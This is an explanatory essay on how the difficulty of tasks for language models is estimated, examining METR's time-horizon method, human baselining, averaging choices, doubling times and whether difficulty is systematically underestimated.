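# How the difficulty of tasks given to language models is estimated, and whether it is underestimated

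## What it means for a task to be difficult, and what the claim of underestimation says

The difficulty of a task is how hard it is for a given kind of solver under given conditions. Evaluators of language models need to estimate it because a pass or a failure means little by itself. Failing a problem that most specialists also fail is a very different finding from failing one that a child can do. Researchers estimate difficulty from the time people need, from who succeeds and who fails, from step counts, from ratings of what a task requires, and quite often by guessing. These methods disagree more than one might expect. The claim of underestimation is that the estimates tend to make tasks seem easier for a model than they are, which leads evaluators to judge the model too harshly.

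The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do things like generate, translate or summarise text. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, each of which can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common but rough rule of thumb equates one token with three quarters of an English word. For models such as Claude and Gemini, *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports well over 0.75 words per token for the most common words, and only 0.35 to 0.45 for words picked at random from a large English dictionary.

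Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves results on problems that need several steps. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, plus software that lets it act, read the result and act again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. A success rate is either the share of tasks that a model gets right or the share of its attempts at one task that succeed, so it helps to check which definition a published figure uses.

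### Four meanings of difficulty

Difficulty can mean human working time, or how long a qualified person takes to finish the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this scale for its time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* states the underlying assumption that a task that takes a person an hour is presumably harder than one that takes a minute. Any task can be placed on this scale, but time also grows with tedium. For example, copying out a telephone directory takes days even though it is easy.

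Difficulty can also mean the share of solvers who fail, which depends heavily on who the solvers are. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the solvers were all language models. The paper collected the published results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and inferred the difficulty of each question from the pattern of passes and failures. It used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of solvers together. The resulting estimates had mostly weak correlations with measures based on people, such as school grade and expert ratings.

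A third measure of difficulty is the number of steps, but the same paper shows that it can be unreliable. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, questions with more steps tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean an identical order, and 0 no relation). On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the correlation was −0.08.

In the fourth meaning, difficulty is what a task demands of its solver in knowledge, attention, memory or long inference. This gives a profile of several demands rather than the single number that the other measures give. Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, start from the observation that evaluators often do not know how much of a failure comes from the language in a task, such as a story the solver has to follow, and how much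 comes from the reasoning or common sense the task also needs.

A task can be difficult because of its cognitive load, the amount a solver must hold and process at once. The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s, from work on problem solving, to improve teaching. Intrinsic load comes from the problem and extraneous load from its presentation, so adding five irrelevant sentences to a puzzle raises the extraneous load but not the intrinsic load. (A third kind, germane load, is the effort of building lasting knowledge.) *CogniLoad*, by Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, applies the theory to language models, using logic puzzles whose intrinsic difficulty, share of distracting statements and length can be set separately. However, the theory describes human working memory, and whether the same things burden a model has to be tested.

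Measures also differ in whose difficulty they capture. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) sorts signals of difficulty by whether they come from people or from models, and by whether they depend on the task. For example, a convoluted sentence is hard to read whatever the task, but disagreement among the people labeling it depends on the task because it arises only once they have a question to answer about the sentence.

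### One small task, ranked four ways

Compare two tasks: counting the letters in "strawberry", and naming the capital of Mongolia.

Counting ten letters and naming the capital of Mongolia are about equally difficult by working time, since a person who can do either task needs only a few seconds. Naming the capital is harder by the share of people who fail, because nearly every literate adult can count ten letters but many don't know Ulaanbaatar. Counting the letters is harder by number of steps, since it takes ten and naming the capital takes one. The tasks also differ in what they demand of a person. Naming the capital requires a single fact, while counting the letters requires attention and a running tally but no knowledge beyond counting. These demands may differ for a language model.

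Barolo explains that models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as tokens rather than as a row of letters. To count the letters, a model has to use what it learned in training about how each token is spelled, so the task requires special knowledge that a reader of English doesn't need.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight modest-sized models (2 to 32 billion parameters). With written reasoning switched off and no worked examples in the prompt, the models counted the characters in an English word correctly 97.7% of the time when the word was a single token, but only 46.2% when it was six tokens or more. With reasoning switched on, accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to have more letters, so length probably explains some of the drop. *SyntaxBench* also tested random strings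 of letters, which tokenizers split into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English). At every token count where the two could be compared, the models counted the random strings more accurately than the English words, whereas a person would be unlikely to find random letters easier to count.

Tokens make the task more demanding, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that splitting a word into tokens need not destroy any information about its letters. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model that has learned how many r's each token contains can add 1, 0 and 2 to get 3.

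Models vary widely in how well they count letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, Larni and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 69.8% to 88.0% to 95.8% as the model grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters, though these models had four worked examples in the prompt. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still made mistakes on slight variants in November 2025. The paper also offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence that a model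 can count letters.

### The claim as an argument

The claim of underestimation is easier to test as an argument with separate premises:

1. Evaluators judge a task by what it demands of people.
2. Models face demands that people do not.
3. Evaluators do not correct for those extra demands.
4. No error of equal size runs the other way.

Therefore evaluators systematically understate how difficult tasks are for models.

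Published work partly supports the premise that evaluators judge difficulty by how hard tasks are for people. Under the heading "Difficult for whom?", Kordi and colleagues list five earlier papers on training models with easy and hard examples, four of which based difficulty at least partly on people. The time people take to complete a task is also, by definition, a human measure. But the premise is false when researchers infer difficulty only from models' results, as Kordi and colleagues did.

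The best evidence that a task places extra demands on a model comes from experiments that remove one of those demands. If a model fails to count the letters in a word but succeeds once the word is spelled out with spaces, the tokens were the obstacle. If it still fails, there is another problem. Weak correlations between human and model difficulty are weaker evidence. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic scoring of short written answers, found that how consistently human raters scored an item did not predict how well language models scored it, and warned against using either as a stand-in for the other. That supports the view that people and models find different things hard, but it doesn't show whether the human measure is too low or too high.

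Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that evaluators mostly do not correct for the difference. They say researchers routinely warn that a model can pass a test without having the ability, but seldom consider that a model may have the ability and fail because of an auxiliary demand, one that comes from how the ability is tested. Yet their paper also describes a case where someone made the correction. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. A year later, Andrew Lampinen noted that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. One case cannot settle how common such corrections are, but a count of published evaluations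 that checked for these mismatches would come much closer.

The premise about errors in the other direction matters most and is the easiest to forget. Without it, the other three show only that some understatement occurs. Models don't tire or read slowly as people do, and they may have stored far more facts, so rating tasks by human performance will make some look harder for a model than they are. *The Shared Word* (2026) gives an example from Dutch word puzzles. On 43 items all three human judgments were wrong, which made these the hardest in the set by human failure, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them. The human ranking was still informative, since model accuracy generally rose with the number of correct human judgments. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, went from 17.8% on the items that everyone got wrong to 46.8% on those that everyone got right. But for the strongest model, a rating based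 on people would have badly overstated the difficulty of those 43 items. Supporting the premise requires measuring both kinds of error on the same tasks and for the same models, then comparing their sizes.

### Why direction and place matter

A task's difficulty is understated when the estimate is below the true difficulty, and overstated when it is above. The consequences of an error depend on where it occurs.

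Underestimating the difficulty of a test task makes a model look weaker than it is. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a programming task takes a qualified person 15 minutes, when it really takes an hour. If a model fails it, the evaluator concludes that the model cannot do 15-minute tasks, although it has only failed an hour-long one. If the evaluator instead estimates an hour for a task that really takes 15 minutes, a model that passes gets credit for an hour's work and looks stronger than it is. Leaked answers also make models look stronger. Bengio and colleagues describe how models trained on benchmark questions get inflated scores, because recalling an answer is easier than working it out.

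An evaluator may underrate a model on a test, yet overrate it on the work that the test is meant to predict. Test tasks tend to be tidy. Second Thoughts describes those behind METR's time horizon as isolated projects with clear criteria for success, whereas much ordinary work has unclear goals and involves other people. A forecaster who treats an hour of such work as no harder than an hour-long test task understates its difficulty and will expect too much of the model. The two errors may offset each other and produce a sensible forecast by luck.

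How far this excuses a failure depends on what the task is for. If a test of analogical reasoning happens to require counting, a failure to count should not settle whether the model can reason by analogy. But if someone needs the letters counted, the model is bad at that job, whatever the reason.

Estimates are systematically too low if they are too low on average across tasks. Suppose four tasks each take a qualified person 60 minutes. One evaluator estimates 40, 80, 50 and 70 minutes. Every estimate is wrong, but the average is 60, so the errors are random. A second evaluator estimates 40, 45, 35 and 40 minutes. That average is 40, a systematic error of 20 minutes. Averaging over more tasks reduces random error. If single estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the errors are independent, the average over 100 tasks will typically be off by about 2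 minutes (20 divided by the square root of 100). The second evaluator's average stays 20 minutes too low however many tasks there are.

Random error can still make the difficulty estimate for a single task badly wrong, but the claim of underestimation is about the average, and striking examples are poor evidence for an average. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* states that its examples were selected from a few attempts to trip the models up. Such examples prove that surprising failures exist. Finding out whether estimates are too low or too high on average requires tasks that were chosen without knowledge of how the models would do.

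## Difficulty as the time people need

The most direct way to learn how long a task takes people is to time them doing it. METR is the main user of this measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon and assigned a length to each of 170 tasks, from one second to 30 hours. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures at those lengths and reads the time horizon off the curve, so any error in the lengths affects the horizon. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon should be twice as long.

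### How METR gives a task its length

The 170 tasks come from three collections:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the solver has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it.
- RE-Bench supplied seven difficult research engineering tasks in machine learning, all rated at eight hours.
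- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR added these to have something easy enough for models from before 2023.

In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors acknowledged that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models. But if it tends to pick tasks with obstacles that only models face, the human times will understate how hard those tasks are for a model.

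To time a task, METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt it. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

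According to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, HCAST baseliners were paid $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. A baseliner who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest baseliner also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

Software then scores the result, and an attempt at an HCAST task counts as a success if it reaches the task's target score. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of the task and leaves out the failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 succeeded, so nearly half were left out. On the much shorter SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

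RE-Bench instead fixes the length of each task at eight hours and measures how good a solution people can produce in that time. METR averages the scores of people who worked for seven to nine hours and uses the result as the pass mark for models. Any error in these tasks would therefore affect the pass mark rather than the length.

When METR has no reliable human time for a task, perhaps because nobody succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing that the task worked.

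### Failed attempts and the choice of average

Suppose four baseliners attempt a task. Three of them succeed, after 2, 3 and 6 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8.

METR drops the fourth attempt. The geometric mean of the other three is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or 3.3 hours, and their arithmetic mean is 3.7 hours. The geometric mean is lower unless all the times are equal, because one slow person raises it less. According to the January note, people's times vary so much that using the arithmetic mean would raise METR's averages by about 25%.

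The two averages suit different purposes. If the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve, the geometric mean estimates the median time, which is a sensible meaning of "how long this takes". An employer budgeting for a hundred such jobs needs the arithmetic mean, because the slow workers must be paid too. As estimates of that mean, METR's task lengths are about a fifth too low.

Dropping the failures is harder to defend. The fourth person worked for 8 hours without finishing, so 8 hours is a lower bound on the time that person needed. Using it gives a geometric mean of 4.1 hours (the fourth root of 2 × 3 × 6 × 8), which is 25% longer than METR's figure. If the person would have needed 16 hours, the mean would be 4.9 hours.

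METR drops failures because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. We also learn little about a task that takes most people three hours when someone gives up after one. Counting that attempt as 1 hour would pull the mean in the example down to 2.4 hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, avoids this by treating the attempt as evidence that the task takes *more* than an hour. The January note acknowledges that this method would make METR's task lengths longer.

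ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), estimates that models' horizons are 28 to 47% longer when failed attempts are taken into account. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A correction of that size would raise it to between 6 hours 10 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes.

ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger who says that AI wrote practically all the code, so someone else needs to check the exact percentages. The direction of the bias is not in much doubt, since METR agrees that dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look weaker. The bias is probably larger for long tasks, because about half of the attempts failed on HCAST and RE-Bench, compared with only about 5% on the shorter SWAA tasks.

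This supports the claim that difficulty is underestimated, but the effect comes from a rule about which data to keep, and would arise even if models and people found exactly the same things hard. It is also small next to the uncertainty METR already reports. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### Newcomers and people who know the project

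Most professional work draws on what the worker already knows about the project. METR deliberately makes its tasks self-contained, so they don't require this knowledge. Its baseliners are therefore low-context workers, who are new to the project like a contractor or a new employee, rather than high-context workers, who already know it.

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained the code on a small set of METR's own pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the issues.

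They also ran AI agents on the same issues. The agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. This makes sense, since an agent also starts with no knowledge of the project. An evaluator who rated these issues by maintainers' times would have understated their difficulty for an agent by a factor of 5 or more, and concluded that the agent struggles with 10-minute jobs.

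For someone who wants to know how much of a maintainer's work a model can do, the error is in the opposite direction. At the same ratios, a task that takes a contractor 2 hours would take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. METR says on its measurements page that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals have much more context in their daily jobs. It suggests reading a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours.

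The factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of issues in METR's own code, where knowing the code is a large part of the work, so it shouldn't be applied to the whole task collection. Prior knowledge saves less time on a self-contained HCAST task, so the gap there is probably smaller, but the comparison covers only the pull requests.

The time a task takes depends on skill as well as context. The January note says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, but it gives no figure. Compared with the times those engineers would need, METR's task lengths are too long, which makes the models look stronger than they should.

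### Three people from one network

Witkin mainly objects that METR's baseliners are few and come from one social circle. The HCAST team recruited them mostly through the professional network of METR's employees. About 140 engineers made 563 attempts. Witkin estimates that, without the failed attempts, each task has about three completion times, often from the same people, and that the hard tasks probably have fewer. He argues that results from such a sample can't generalize to software engineers as a whole.

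This objection raises two problems, and the small sample is the less serious one. If one qualified person's time on a task typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.3, as the reanalysis of 29 November suggests, the geometric mean of three such times will typically be off by a factor of 1.6 (2.3 raised to the power of 1 over the square root of 3). That's a poor estimate for a single task, but if the errors are independent, the average length of 100 tasks will be off by only about 5%. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times in the horizon estimates, the horizons' confidence intervals became only 14% wider.

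Selection is the bigger worry because it would cause a systematic error. If everyone in METR's network is faster than the engineers a reader has in mind, every task length is too short. ErnestScribbler tested the effect of such an error by supposing that all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. This moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, which for Claude Opus 4.5 would mean a horizon anywhere from about 2 hours to about 11.

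The calculation shows how large an error could be, but doesn't show that METR has made one. Whether the task lengths are too short or too long also depends on which engineers they are compared with. They are probably too short for the average software engineer, who is probably slower than graduates of leading universities with contacts at METR, but they are too long for the best engineers at an AI company.

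Witkin also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long they take, since they earn more by working slowly. If baseliners did stretch out their work, METR's task lengths would be too long and models would look too strong. But the bonuses rewarded speed. For a baseliner on $80 an hour and a task with an average time of 5 hours, being the fastest earns a bonus of $400, as much as 5 hours of work. A baseliner with a good chance of being fastest therefore has a strong reason to hurry, while one with no chance earns more by taking longer. We can't tell from the pay rules alone which effect was larger.

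METR's baseliners may not have been well motivated. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that METR has acknowledged they were not that well incentivized. The post uses a different kind of horizon from METR's, based on where the results of models and people intersect. With METR's data as they stand, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 444 billion minutes, an absurd value that the author warns against taking literally. If well-motivated people are assumed to do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the value drops to 35.9 minutes. METR's own horizon is far less sensitive to such changes, since halving every task length would only halve it. But judging whether a model has caught up with people on long tasks requires knowing how hard the people were trying.

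METR's January note responds to critics in general, without naming Witkin, but concedes much of what he says about precision. It acknowledges that some tasks have estimated rather than measured times, that the rest have few measurements, and that different conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Its author admits having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

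The note defends the growth rate instead. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had the longest tasks wrong by a factor of 2 and the shortest ones right, the error would be one doubling out of 13. The reanalysis supports this, since its doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation. However, it could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

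This seems to me a good defense of the long-run trend and no defense at all of single horizons,

 and the note's author claims no more than that.

### Long tasks that nobody has timed

The defense is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. Kwa and colleagues' summary of the human data covers 169 tasks, of which 148 had measured times and 21, all from HCAST, had only researchers' estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, have lengths supplied by an expert because METR had no human times or judged them invalid. In the earlier collection, 12% of tasks lacked measured times.

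These tasks are spread unevenly over the scale. In the January note, written before the enlargement, the author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR systematically misjudges how long those tasks take, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR has since needed even longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the original tasks mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and its measurements page warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The added tasks are *estimated* to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's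 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A rough calculation shows why evaluators turn to estimates for tasks this long. A month of work is about 167 hours, so at HCAST's rates, one attempt at a month-long task would cost $8,000 to $17,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the existing longer tasks, getting three successful times for one task would take six attempts, or about 1,000 hours of work and $50,000 to $100,000. Three such tasks would take about 3,000 hours, more than the 2,529 hours spent on all the baselines in the original paper.

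### Sorting tasks into time bands

A cheaper method is to ask people who know the field to read each task and pick a time band for it, such as 15 minutes to an hour. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has ratings of this kind. Its tasks come from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django. They were filtered to keep only those that are well specified and that software can check, though some faulty ones got through. Annotators judged how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

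Time bands are coarse even when the annotator picks the right one. An evaluator who needs a single number for the band from 15 minutes to an hour might use its geometric midpoint, 30 minutes, but a task in that band could take anywhere from half to twice that long.

Kwa and colleagues compared the annotators' estimates with the times of paid contractors and found that the estimates were too low, especially for the easiest tasks. The difference in context plausibly explains this. Suppose a newcomer needs half an hour to get to know the code. A 10-minute fix then takes 40 minutes, four times the estimate, while a 4-hour fix takes 4.5 hours, only an eighth more than the estimate.

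If this explanation is correct, the annotators may have estimated quite well, but for a different kind of worker from those who were timed. A fairer test would ask them how long a newcomer would take and then time newcomers.

Whatever the cause, the error affects weak models more than strong ones. A weak model succeeds mainly on easy tasks, whose lengths are the most understated, so its horizon comes out shorter than it would with contractors' times. A stronger model's horizon is understated less, so progress between the two appears too fast. This may be part of why Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

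Time bands also weaken a common reply to Witkin, that METR's trend must be sound because other benchmarks show similar trends. A commenter at Transformer, apparently Witkin, objects that many of the times on those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, not measurements. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence for the trend if they share sources of error. The objection partly applies to SWE-bench Verified, though Kwa and colleagues were able to detect how its annotators erred by using METR's measured times.

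Price is another easily obtained proxy for time, but it has worked less well. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the website Upwork, which paid more than $1 million in total. The METR note reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs would be expected to take longer and so defeat more models. The note's author doesn't know why. Price may be a poor guide to how long these jobs take, or the longer jobs may not be harder for models. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help show which explanation is right.

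Even when human times are accurate, tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, depending on the kind of work. The same note reports that models' horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. An evaluator who treated an hour of screen work as equal in difficulty to an hour of programming would understate the difficulty of the screen work for a model by far more than any of METR's rules for averaging could.

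## From task lengths to a model's time horizon

The curve that METR fits to a model's passes and failures is an S-shaped logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues had each model attempt each task about eight times, and they assumed that the chance of success falls with task length like this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human working time, and h and β are numbers that differ between models. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 minute to 2 matters as much as going from 4 hours to 8. Software searches for the h and β that make the model's actual record most likely.

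The formula is easier to use with odds. The natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), equals β times the number of doublings from the task's length up to the horizon. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task has to be shorter than 4 hours by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes. The same method gives the rest of the curve:

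| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 95% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A model with a 4-hour horizon can fail some shorter tasks and pass some longer ones. This model, for example, passes about a third of 8-hour tasks. The time the model itself takes isn't used in the calculation, so a 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 4 hours.

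The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That is a factor of almost 11, which implies a slope of only 0.4. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to figures that the forum user tdo posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The 50% horizon therefore more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose by 8%.

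Some of that discrepancy is probably noise in the slopes. Nguyen and Fithian repeated a test that Alexander Barry had run for METR, in which all models share one slope. The shared slope predicted results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two can't diverge as they did for Opus 4.5.

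The logistic curve is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler's mathematical programming problems, then tried a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with working time itself. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper recommends reading a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark rather than a measurement of how a model's reasoning fails.

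### Horizons and doubling times so far

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly 12 doublings.

Growth has since been faster. After METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the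 work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range.

The recent values are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally.

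The main reason, Lee explains, is that METR can estimate a horizon only from a mix of tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Because the model failed few of the long tasks, the data can show that its horizon is at least several hours but provide only a weak upper bound.

A calculation shows why METR stopped trusting values above 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon passes 65% of 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon passes 77%. METR had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. If we treat them all as 8-hour tasks, the share that a model passes has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a difference of 12 points could well be chance. METR needed more long tasks, because extra attempts at the same tasks don't help much. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either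 passed every attempt at a task or failed every one 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

METR added longer tasks in the update of 20 November 2026, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues add in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks let the curve bend again, but many of the new lengths are estimates, so the horizon now depends more on how good those estimates are.

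### Errors that shift the horizons and errors that change the trend

Suppose three models, released at seven-month intervals, have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the true horizons are 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the doubling time is still seven months. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope.

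The error still matters for forecasting, because it changes when the line reaches any given length. If the estimated lengths are half the true ones, every milestone appears to come one doubling time, or seven months, later than it really does. If they are a tenth of the true ones, the difference is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose METR estimates 1-minute tasks correctly, but each time its estimate doubles, the true length grows by a factor of 2.2. After ten doublings, METR would estimate 17 hours for a task that really takes 44. If the measured doubling time of the time horizon were seven months, the true one would then be 6.2 months. If the true length grew by a factor of only 1.8 with each doubling of the estimate, the true doubling time would be 8.3 months.

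Such an error has little effect on the trend over the whole history, but it can distort a recent trend much more, because a recent trend covers only a few doublings. Say the best horizon goes from 2 hours to 16 hours in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the estimate for the 2-hour tasks is right but the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, there were only two doublings, and each took six months. Overestimating how long the longest tasks take could therefore exaggerate the recent speed-up.

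The choice of tasks can also make horizons wrong, even if the human times are accurate. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon. But the slope is unaffected only if the tasks are too easy or too hard by the same amount at every length. If the short tasks were unusually easy and the long ones unusually hard, progress would look slower than it is.

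### Whether difficulty rises with the logarithm of time

The formula assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the logarithm of time with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one.

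A horizon inside the flat stretch is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model passes 55% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, which puts its horizon at about 8 minutes. A model that passes five percentage points more tasks at every length is barely stronger, but its horizon is 30 minutes, about two doublings longer. Nguyen and Fithian consider going from 30 minutes to 5 hours a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

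Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the shared-slope version of METR's curve on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the difference was within the noise. The gains were largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

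They also calculated each model's ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's numbers may be a good measure of ability on these tasks, but a less accurate estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

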